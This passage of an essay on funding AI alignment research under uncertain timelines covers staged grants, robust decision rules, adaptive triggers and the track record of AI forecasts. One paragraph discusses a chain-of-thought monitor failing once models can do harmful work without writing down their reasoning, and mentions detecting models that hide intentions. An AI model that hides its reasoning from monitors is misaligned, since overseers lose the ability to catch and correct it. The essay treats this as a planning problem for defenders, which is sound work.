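Waiting helps if the useful information will arrive anyway. The funder doesn't have to pay anyone to find out which company leads in 2028 or whether models still reason in readable text. But it may never find out whether the mathematicians' central theorem is provable unless somebody tries to prove it.

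Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, compares these two kinds of uncertainty. In one example, a project worth $2.80 when finished needs $1 for its first phase, after which there is a 50% chance that it is finished and a 50% chance that it needs another $4. Its expected cost is $3, so an investor who must commit to the whole project should refuse. An investor who can stop if it needs the other $4 should start, because the expected gain is 0.5 × $2.80 − $1 = $0.40. Waiting would reveal nothing about the second phase, so there is no reason to delay.

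In the other example, the project costs $3 now and is worth $3.20, but next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability, whatever the investor does. Starting now gains $0.20, while waiting and starting only if the cost falls gains $0.60 on average. The two examples involve similar amounts of money and risk, but they call for opposite decisions because of where the information comes from.

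Most alignment projects involve some uncertainty that the work itself can reduce and some that depends on other people's choices. Engineers will learn how hard it is to catch a model that hides its intentions by working on the problem, but AI companies decide the design of the models they have to monitor. A funder could pay now for the work that teaches it something and delay the work that depends on those companies' decisions. For instance, the engineers might test three ways to detect deception on today's models before building a polished version for any one company.

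Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, derive a rule for a longer series of stages. Their project pays nothing until the last stage is complete, and its backers can stop at any point. Let m be the expected benefit of completing it, s the standard deviation of that benefit, and C the expected cost of all the remaining work. If the possible benefits follow a normal distribution, and s shrinks in proportion to C as the work proceeds, the backers should continue as long as

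C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ m],

where Y is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s. The right-hand side is the average of all the values of Y that are at least m.

Suppose the remaining cost, C, is $10 million and s is also $10 million. Someone who had to commit all the money at once would want an expected benefit of more than $10 million. Someone who can stop partway should start if the expected benefit is just over $3 million. If s is more than about 1.25 times C, starting is worthwhile even when the expected benefit is zero, because the backers will pay for completion only if the early results are very good.

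This greatly favours risky research, but Roberts and Weitzman leave out interest and deadlines, and they assume that each dollar reduces the uncertainty by the same amount. A theory programme could spend four years on preliminary results and learn nothing about whether its main idea works. It would then cost most of what a single large commitment would, even if the grant agreement provided for reviews. This is another reason for the mathematicians to begin with the hardest part.

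### Grants with stopping points

In 1980, the US government was considering a large programme to make liquid fuel from coal. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin thought the government should ask whether the fuel was promising enough to research further, rather than the usual question of whether to launch a crash programme. For a $10 billion research programme and a possible industry of a million barrels a day, they calculated that the government should go ahead with the research unless it expected the fuel to cost over $11 a barrel more than imported oil. Research could therefore be worth funding even if the fuel would probably lose money.

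The mathematicians' programme might work the same way. Suppose it costs $1 million a year for seven years, and a theory finished in time would be worth $40 million to the funder. The approach has a 20% chance of being sound, and the first year will show whether it is. The hazard rate is 15%.

If the funder pays the full $7 million upfront, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.35 × $40 million, or $2.8 million, so the programme is a bad use of money. If it starts by paying $1 million for the first year, it pays the other $6 million only when the approach is sound and the deadline hasn't arrived. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.86, or about 17%, so the expected cost falls to about $2 million. The expected benefit is still $2.8 million, because the funder stops only programmes that would have failed anyway. The first year is therefore worth funding.

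The result depends on how well the review identifies sound approaches. If it wrongly stops half of them, the expected benefit is $1.4 million and the expected cost about $1.5 million, even if no unsound approach gets through. On these figures, the review has to recognise at least 57% of sound approaches, which could be hard in a field where people disagree about what progress looks like. The mathematicians and the funder should agree in advance what would count as progress, such as a definition that survives every known counterexample, or a proof that no definition of a certain kind can work. Such a proof would end one line of research but might save several other teams from trying it.

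Reviews don't have to be frequent. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four stopping points would be nearly as good as continual review, and found that even one was a fair approximation. For the mathematicians, that might mean decisions after one, three and five years. More frequent reviews could do harm if people chose easy problems to have something to show, or if good mathematicians refused to move for a contract that might end in a few months. If the funder has many possible approaches, it must also decide how much to explore, which is a bandit problem.

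Some public agencies already manage research in stages. At the US energy research agency ARPA-E, programme directors can recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, and the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes this as an obligation too. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal data to examine how staff use these powers. Staff often changed projects, especially their schedules, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or schedule was cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. The cuts may have disrupted the research, or staff may have correctly chosen the weaker projects to cut. Goldstein and Kearney concluded that active management can make public research funding more productive if the agency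 is also willing to take large risks at the start.

The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is also an example, from AI safety. The programme aimed to use AI under mathematical safety guarantees, and ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop machine learning for it. According to the call for proposals for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first phase funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. ARIA then cancelled that part of the programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple said that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so improving the mathematical tools would be more useful than building specialised AI systems to use them. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), confirms that ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

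The staged plan let ARIA change its mind before it had spent the large sum. But its main reason for doing so was the speed of AI progress elsewhere, which it could have observed without paying for the proposals. Flexibility didn't lead ARIA to abandon foundational work. It kept what Ammann calls "long-horizon technical bets" on theory and infrastructure, although the programme ends in late 2027, and the change gave the tools more money. It is too early to know whether the change was right.

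### Moving from short plans to long ones

Moving from short plans to long ones may be easier than the reverse. The best reason to think so is that someone who prepares for 2029 and is wrong will still have time to do something else once 2029 passes, while someone who prepares for 2045 and is wrong may find out only a few months before the deadline, when it is too late to change.

But even if there is time to do something else, there may not be enough. Suppose training a researcher takes five years. A funder can start training people in December 2026, or spend three years on urgent projects first and start in December 2029.

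| Deadline | Years of work if training starts in 2026 | Years of work if training starts in 2029 | Share lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2029 | 0 | 0 | None |
| December 2033 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| December 2036 | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| December 2046 | 15 | 12 | 20% |

The claim therefore holds well if the alternative to a very early deadline is a very late one, but it fails for deadlines seven to ten years away, where losing three years can remove most or all of the benefit. Ord's 2026 median for transformative AI is 2038, not long after that range. Extra money in 2034 can't replace the lost years, because it takes time to turn a first-year student into an experienced researcher, establish a university department, or build a network of trusted contacts in another country's government.

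Moving from long plans to short ones isn't always hard. A student who has spent three years learning to run experiments on large models could join the engineers within weeks if the deadline suddenly seemed close, while a student of decision theory might need a year of retraining. The difficulty of switching therefore depends heavily on how specialised people have become, as well as on how long their original plan was. Ord's preference for general resources still makes sense. A funder who doesn't know which deadline to expect should lean towards training that is useful for several kinds of alignment work, unless it has good reason to need a particular specialist.

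The funder can also begin training on a small scale. Five students and two supervisors cost much less than a department, and expanding that group in 2029 would probably be quicker than starting a new one. Pindyck describes how oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them, because uncertainty about prices had made the right to drill later more valuable. A small training programme similarly buys the option to expand later. The funder would lose most of the money if the deadline came in 2029, but it would have some experienced researchers by 2032 if the deadline came later.

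## The case for work that holds up in many futures

Most of the calculations so far need a probability for each deadline. Some researchers think a planner shouldn't rely on one set of probabilities when well-informed people disagree this much. They would instead look for work that does reasonably well whether the deadline comes in 2028 or 2046.

### Declining to choose one forecast

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define deep uncertainty as a situation in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces affect one another, what probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. Our funder faces all three problems. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how far AI can speed up AI research, forecasts for the next few years range from about 10% to well over half, and Forethought's two estimators value the same futures very differently.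 More evidence may not settle these disagreements in time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that people with similar training in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Ord would average the experts' forecasts and plan on the result. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) states the usual objection, that the best plan for one forecast may turn out badly, or even catastrophically, under other forecasts that the evidence hasn't ruled out. On climate policy, the philosopher John Broome would still make his best guess and maximise expected value, because he thinks expected value theory has such good foundations.

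Anyone who refuses to choose one forecast must also refuse to say how much they trust each one, because those weights would combine the forecasts into one. Suppose one expert gives a 70% chance of a deadline within two years and another gives 10%. A funder that trusts the first expert twice as much as the second has in effect accepted a 50% chance, and can use it to calculate expected value.

### Three plans and three deadlines

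Suppose the funder can spend its whole budget on near-term work, all of it on long-term work, or half on each. The deadline may come in 2, 8 or 20 years. The illustrative figures below show how much good each plan would do, in arbitrary units.

| Plan | Deadline in 2 years | Deadline in 8 years | Deadline in 20 years | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term work only | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
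| Long-term work only | 0 | 12 | 16 | 0 | 10 |
| Split | 6 | 11 | 13 | 6 | 4 |

The maximin rule is to choose the plan whose worst possible result is best. Here that rules out long-term work, which achieves nothing if the deadline comes in two years, but it gives no basis for choosing between the other two plans.

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of plan j in future f is

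max P(k, f) − P(j, f),

where P is the good a plan does and the maximum is taken over every available plan k. If the deadline comes in 20 years, near-term work does 6 units of good when the funder could have had 16, so its regret is 10. The split's largest regret is only 4, so the rule picks the split. Lempert and colleagues sometimes divide regret by the best result available, because losing $100 matters less to somebody who could have made a million than to somebody who could have made $200. This also favours the split, which never loses more than 40% of the best result. Near-term work can lose 63% and long-term work can lose everything.

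Expected value may or may not agree, depending on the forecast.

| Chances of a deadline in 2, 8 and 20 years | Near-term work only | Long-term work only | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 8.6 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 9.2 | 4.0 | 7.7 |

The split is the best plan in the first row because of diminishing returns. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, half the money would do half the good, and the split would yield 5, 10 and 11. Its expected value would then be halfway between those of the other two plans, so it could never beat both. In the main table, the split does better than that because the first engineers and mathematicians achieve more than later ones. An even split would still be the best choice under minimax regret without diminishing returns, since its largest regret would be 5. A funder who splits its budget to limit its largest regret avoids a large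 mistake, but should expect to do somewhat less good on average.

### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, extends this comparison to far more than three futures. Analysts list the actions a planner could take, the uncertainties the planner can't control, how these might interact, and the measures of success. A computer then works out how each plan would do in hundreds to millions of combinations. If a plan has little regret in a wide range of futures, the computer searches for futures in which the plan does badly. The analysts revise the plan or decide they can accept the risk, and search again.

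Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example, in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and both together. They tested these policies in 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology offered increasing returns to scale or people learned about it by adopting it. A government that doubts those conditions can check them before it pays for a subsidy.

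Our funder could look for conditions that would make the split fail. For example, the theory might need at least four mathematicians, while half the budget pays for only two, who never finish. The split might then yield 6, 5 and 4. Its largest regret would be 12, larger than that of either specialised plan. Before dividing its money, the funder should ask both teams for the smallest budget on which they could succeed.

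Lempert and colleagues would also ask how much the probabilities would have to change to alter the decision. Suppose an eight-year deadline stays one and a half times as likely as a twenty-year one, whatever the chance of a two-year deadline. Long-term work then has the highest expected value if the chance of a two-year deadline is below about 23%, near-term work does if it is above about 53%, and the split does in between. Ord's forecast is below about 23%, so it favours long-term work. Lifland and colleagues' range of 35–65% for the end of 2027 alone favours either the split or near-term work. A funder unsure whether the chance is 30% or 45% can choose the split, because it is best at both.

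### Signals for changing the plan

A plan can also hold up in many futures by changing as events unfold. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to decide in advance what should prompt a change. The paper applies the method to water management in the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, where planners don't know how quickly the climate will change. Option value measures how much flexibility is worth, and these pathways add a plan for when to use it.

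Haasnoot and colleagues define an action's adaptation tipping point as the conditions under which it no longer meets the planner's objectives. The planner estimates when each action would reach that point in each scenario, then draws the possible sequences of actions like a metro map. In one example, current policy misses its targets after four years, and switching to action B gains only about five more. Actions A and D work for a century in every scenario, and action C works in all but one. Choosing C is therefore risky, but the planner can reduce the risk by watching for the bad scenario and preparing to switch. The measurements the planner watches are called signposts, and the values that should prompt action are called triggers.

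A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the action it prompts. Suppose the engineers' monitor reads a model's written reasoning, and will stop being useful once models can do two hours' worth of harmful work without writing anything down. If the amount of work models can do this way doubles every six months and a replacement monitor takes a year to build, the funder should order the replacement when that amount reaches 30 minutes. If it doubles every three months, the trigger should be 7.5 minutes. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra did 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down. Doing mathematics isn't the same as doing harm, but on this rough measure the engineers should already be working on the replacement.

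Researchers disagree about how binding such triggers should be. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) calls for advance commitments and warns that without them, policies risk paralysis or improvised responses once a crisis has begun. Sarma and colleagues also want clear triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and many other milestones that once would have seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose beforehand, and people often dispute whether AI has crossed it.

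Such a dispute might arise over OpenAI's figures. Its agents succeeded on 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which could be mistaken for close to half of AI research. A sensible compromise would be for the trigger to require the funder to review its grants within a month, without dictating the decision. This would at least prevent the funder from putting off the question.

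### One robust project or several specialised ones

The split in the table is a portfolio, so neither half has to do well in every future, as long as they don't both fail in the same one. A single project could have the same payoffs of 6, 11 and 13, but it would have to be useful both before an early deadline and many years later.

Projects that hold up in many futures may be rarer than they seem. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest in technical expertise, AI evaluation, trend tracking and forums for international coordination, which they consider worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. But they admit that many of their proposed preparations might not be ready in time under the shortest timelines. A national evaluation institute that takes four years to staff would be too late if transformative AI arrived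 in two, even if it suited the other scenarios well.

Specialised projects can cover the gap. Forethought thinks that detailed plans for reducing risk with ready-to-use techniques are most valuable if AI comes early. A funder could pay for those plans as well as the theory, although many of the plans might be out of date by 2034. It should still check that its projects don't share a weakness. Two monitoring tools that depend on readable reasoning would probably fail together, so paying for both would provide less protection than it appears to.

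The whole field's portfolio matters more than any one funder's. Suppose other funders spend $90 million on near-term work and $10 million on long-term work, and our funder has another $10 million. If it divides its money equally, long-term work gets 14% of the total, but if it gives everything to long-term work, that share rises to 18%. The funder therefore does more to balance the field by concentrating its grants than by dividing them equally. Sarma and colleagues similarly think that individual investors' hedges matter less than whether investors as a whole are prepared for a variety of timelines. Researchers have even more reason to specialise, as Ord advised, because few people can be good at both monitoring software and decision theory.

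### Whether timelines matter at all

Some alignment researchers think a planner can mostly ignore the deadline, because the same core problems need solving on any schedule. Wentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, estimates that building, testing and deploying the best alignment idea available at any given time would take at most about 18 months. If takeoff, a rapid rise in AI's abilities, is further away than that, he argues, researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding. Decisions about training new people depend on whether takeoff is more than about five years away. Whether it comes in 10, 30 or 100 years may matter a great deal for humanity's chances, but it changes few of today's decisions.

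The argument depends on what Wentworth calls convergent subproblems, obstacles that many approaches to alignment have to overcome. Progress on one should help several approaches, so it can be useful in both the near term and the long term. His work on abstraction, for instance, began with agent foundations but might also help people interpret today's models. He doubts that work on defining agency is on the right path if it doesn't address any shared obstacle. The funder could test for this by asking the mathematicians which other approaches would benefit from their first two years of results.

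In the comments, Daniel Paleka replied that the date affects what kind of system researchers will have to align. If AI comes within ten years, it will probably resemble current models, while methods for interpreting those models may fail completely on a later design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters but thought people should study it directly. Adam Jermyn answered that the design can't be fully separated from the date. For example, losing the ability to make chips would delay AI and give researchers time to discover designs that are more efficient in theory but impractical today.

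Another commenter, jacob_cannell, argued that theory has to come early to have any influence. The principles of aerodynamics were decades old when the Wright brothers began experimenting with aeroplanes. If AGI was less than ten years away in 2022, most of the important theory behind it already existed, and it was probably unwise to start a research career that would produce nothing for five years. This is a serious objection to long-term work, but it concerns the theory needed to build AI, and a new theory of alignment may still be useful after the system's design is settled.

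*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* mostly accepts Wentworth's premises but rejects his conclusion. Its author put roughly a 5% chance on an explosive takeoff within five years, and thought a faster version of ordinary progress might also leave only five years. That would lower the expected value of mentoring and of research that needs many successive steps.

That reply has become stronger with time. Wentworth accepted that timelines matter if there is a nontrivial chance of takeoff within about 18 months, but in 2022 he said most forecasters were very confident there wasn't. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, and Lifland and colleagues' range of 35–65% covers only the time before 2028. By Wentworth's standard, a funder now has to consider timelines. The 18-month estimate would also need revising, since AI now does much of the programming.

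The weaker claim that most changes in forecasts shouldn't change anyone's plans still holds. *Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance* treats the difference between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of AGI by 2050 as fairly unimportant once people accept that the chance is substantial. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, argues that a plan that depends on every small update is probably too fragile to pursue. On the table's figures, a funder should keep the split if its estimate of the chance of a two-year deadline rises from 30% to 45%, but move everything to near-term work if the estimate rises from 45% to 60%. Small updates matter only near a point where the best allocation changes, so it helps to know where those points are.

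### Scenario planning for AI governance

Scenario planners describe several possible futures and ask how a policy would do in each. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, recommends this as a complement to forecasting because neither AI experts nor skilled forecasters have predicted AI reliably. If a policy succeeds in some scenarios and fails in others, planners learn which question they most need a forecast to answer.

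Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and think governments should prepare for early AGI in the same way. RAND runs two-hour exercises in which policymakers, technologists and business leaders respond to an imaginary AI crisis. Girven reports 52 sessions based on nine scenarios. Such exercises may reveal that nobody has the authority to make an urgent decision, which estimating the probability of the crisis would not reveal.

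The simplest sets of scenarios vary one thing. The economist Anton Korinek considered three scenarios: AGI in about five years, AGI in about twenty, and business as usual. Anthropic has considered three levels of difficulty for alignment. Combining the two gives nine scenarios, which can bring out tradeoffs that neither list covers alone. For example, a late arrival may be better if alignment is hard, but if alignment is easy, people might prefer to have AI's benefits sooner.

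The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as uncertainties are added. Convergence Analysis thinks people can reason through about four to six uncertainties unaided. One study of European competition law had five uncertainties and 486 combinations. Its researchers examined most of the uncertainties separately, so they could have missed important interactions. Another study, by Kyle Kilian and colleagues, had 14 uncertainties and over 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the combinations to four representative scenarios. But those scenarios are only as good as the experts' forecasts, so the method still depended on the unreliable predictions it was meant to supplement.

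Lempert and colleagues also worry that people who use a small set of scenarios may overlook dangers that build up slowly, because people prefer stories in which one dramatic event changes everything. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of scenarios by computer and looking for policies that do well in almost all of them. This would help only if the model represented AI development reasonably well, and people still disagree about basic questions such as how much a shortage of chips would slow automated research. For a choice between two projects, a table with a few deadlines and honest arguments about the payoffs is probably enough to start with.

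### How the rules can mislead

Under minimax regret, a future that almost nobody expects can strongly influence the choice. Suppose we add a deadline in 40 years, for which near-term work yields 5, long-term work 40 and the split 27. The split's largest regret rises to 13, while that of long-term work stays at 10, so minimax regret now favors long-term work. This would be true even if the new deadline had only a 1% chance, which would hardly affect expected value. Leaving out the two-year deadline would also change the choice to long-term work, because it is best in every remaining future.

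Lempert and colleagues would include doubtful futures at first, then remove any that affect the decision but prove implausible on closer examination. This seems reasonable in practice, but calling a future too implausible means judging its probability. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related problem about counting the futures in which a plan does well. In the original table, long-term work does well in two futures out of three. If the 20-year deadline were replaced with deadlines in 18, 20 and 22 years, long-term work would do well in four out of five, though the world would be the same. Counting futures amounts to treating them as equally likely.

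An option that nobody chooses can also change the decision. Suppose the funder could instead found an institute that takes more than eight years to open and would yield 0, 0 and 24. The best result for a 20-year deadline is now 24 instead of 16. The largest regret rises to 11 for the split and 18 for near-term work, stays at 10 for long-term work, and is 12 for the institute. The funder should therefore switch from the split to long-term work because of an institute it doesn't intend to build. Someone who favored the mathematicians could propose the institute just to cause this switch.

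Mogensen and Thorstad would avoid this by using a fixed standard. If the funder requires at least 6 units of good in every future, near-term work and the split pass whether or not the institute is on the list. A fixed standard also suits catastrophes better, because when nothing could have prevented a disaster, every plan has zero regret even though the outcome is terrible. However, the standard doesn't rank the plans that pass, and a badly run split that yielded 6, 9 and 10 would also pass. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating it as a minimum requirement and choosing among the plans that meet it on other grounds.

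Little practical evidence shows which of these rules leads to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that robust decision making is too new to have a suitable track record on policies whose effects take decades to appear, so its appeal rests mainly on intuition.

Cautious rules can also favor mediocre work. A series of general conferences that yielded 7 units of good in every future would rank first under maximin, although its expected value in the first forecast would be only 7.0, compared with 8.9 for the split. Minimax regret would rule out the conferences because their largest regret is 9. The split isn't the best plan for any of the three deadlines either. That isn't always a fault, but it is one if the funder gives up a large gain to avoid a small loss.

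How much caution makes sense depends on how bad things already look. Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness suits people who want to avoid large losses, and that people unhappy with their present position may care more about the few futures where huge gains are possible. A funder who expects alignment to fail by default is in the second group, and might reasonably prefer a theory with a 5% chance of solving most of the problem to tools that would make every future slightly less dangerous.

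## How far ahead forecasts about AI have been informative

The engineers have to guess what AI will be like in 2028, and the mathematicians have to guess about 2033. Nearcasting and Ord's argument from nearsightedness both depend on the assumption that the guess about 2033 is much less reliable. People have now scored enough old forecasts to test part of that assumption, but few of those about AI were made more than three years ahead.

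### Informative forecasts and calibrated ones

A forecast is informative if it tends to be closer to the truth than a simple rule that anyone could follow. Such rules include giving the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen, and assuming that the current trend will continue or that nothing will change. Being informative is different from being well calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, which they can achieve without knowing anything about the individual cases.

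Suppose a funder asks about 100 possible developments, and 20 of them eventually happen. One forecaster gives every development a 20% chance. Another gives a 60% chance to 20 developments, 12 of which happen, and a 10% chance to the other 80, 8 of which happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps the funder decide which developments to prepare for.

The Brier score shows the difference. It is the average of (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. The first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second 0.12. The score has three parts:

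Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, which here gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Resolution is the average squared distance between the base rate and the real frequency in each group of forecasts. It is zero for the first forecaster and 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04 for the second. A forecaster with no resolution is uninformative, however well calibrated. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so raw scores on different sets of questions are weak evidence of who forecasts better.

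### Five to 25 years ahead

Most old long-range forecasts are impossible to score. Open Philanthropy looked into the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from it. Some forecasts were precise, such as one from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. But a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 gave no standard of accuracy. Another forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would have counted.

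Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. Researchers checking a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000 found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from the age of 15. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time had been 50% sure, which is good calibration, or 90% sure, which is terrible. Without a simple baseline for comparison, nobody can tell whether the successful forecasts were difficult either. Many forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check the results. As a result, debates about long-range forecasting rely mostly on anecdotes.

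One of the few exceptions is a set of forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them once the last 25-year forecasts had come due. The participants estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country. Some were specialists in the subject, and the rest were well-educated people from other fields.

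The table gives their Brier scores. The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the real frequency of change, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

| Subject and method | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
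| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead, and they grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. This was partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which comparing each error with the base rate's allows for. The nuclear specialists' error was about a third of the base rate's at ten years and about half at 25. On borders, the forecasters' error was about two-thirds of the base rate's at ten years and about seven-eighths at 25.

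The specialists did better on nuclear weapons because they could better distinguish the countries that would become nuclear powers from those that would not. They gave countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years an average chance of 72%, and the rest 9%. Nonspecialists gave 52% and 13%. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the specialists had twice the resolution. Expertise made no significant difference to forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions may be enough to predict who will build a bomb, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether its leaders believe its existence is in danger. Long-range forecasting may work best for slow processes that depend on a few causes people can already see.

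People also tended to raise their probability estimates too little as the period got longer. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in the first five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 36% chance of happening within ten years and a 67% chance within 25. A funder can check its own timelines with the same calculation.

These results probably overstate forecasters' ability. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they say that the period was calm. AI has changed much faster than borders do. In addition, only three countries account for all the nuclear declarations.

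A good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes. The nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war in that decade, the specialists' average error on the war questions would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the others. Forecasters who have been right so far that AI would not take over could likewise score worse than others if it did.

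### AI forecasts for the next year

Around the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people about AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results for five benchmarks. The errors in the last two columns are distances from the actual result, in each benchmark's own units.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Actual score | Error if scores had stayed the same | Error of the forecast |
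|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 25.9 | 7.1 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 47 | 20 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 48.1 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 38.7 | 0.7 |

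The median forecast beat the assumption of no change on all five, so it was informative about the coming year. That test is easy to pass when everything is improving, but the software forecast barely passed it when measured from the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 model scored around the time of the survey. From that starting point, assuming no change would have missed by 9.2 points, slightly more than the forecast did.

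The forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Their forecast was still closer than one of no growth from the $4.7 billion given in the survey. Many had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, while revenue grew about 4.8 times.

On public opinion, forecasters would have done better to expect no change. The share of Americans naming computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem rose from about 0.4% to 0.6%, while the median forecast was 2%. Forecasts of danger were mixed. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering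 50% to each, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category within the year.

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Miles Brundage scored his predictions about AI for that year at 0.22. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he had relied on a few optimistic experts or on a sense that a subfield was fashionable.

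### From 18 months to six years

Todd's forecasts for 2026 went wrong much faster. In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before then. Todd predicted higher scores than most of the panel on both tests.

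Other forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Most of the panel expected AI to complete tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. AI passed that point in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

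For a funder, the choice of forecaster mattered more than how far ahead the forecast looked. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted a year in advance that the FrontierMath score would be 40% at the end of 2025, and they were almost exactly right. Todd had eight more months of evidence but forecast a lower score for a date a year later.

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI actually achieved.

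| Achievement | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

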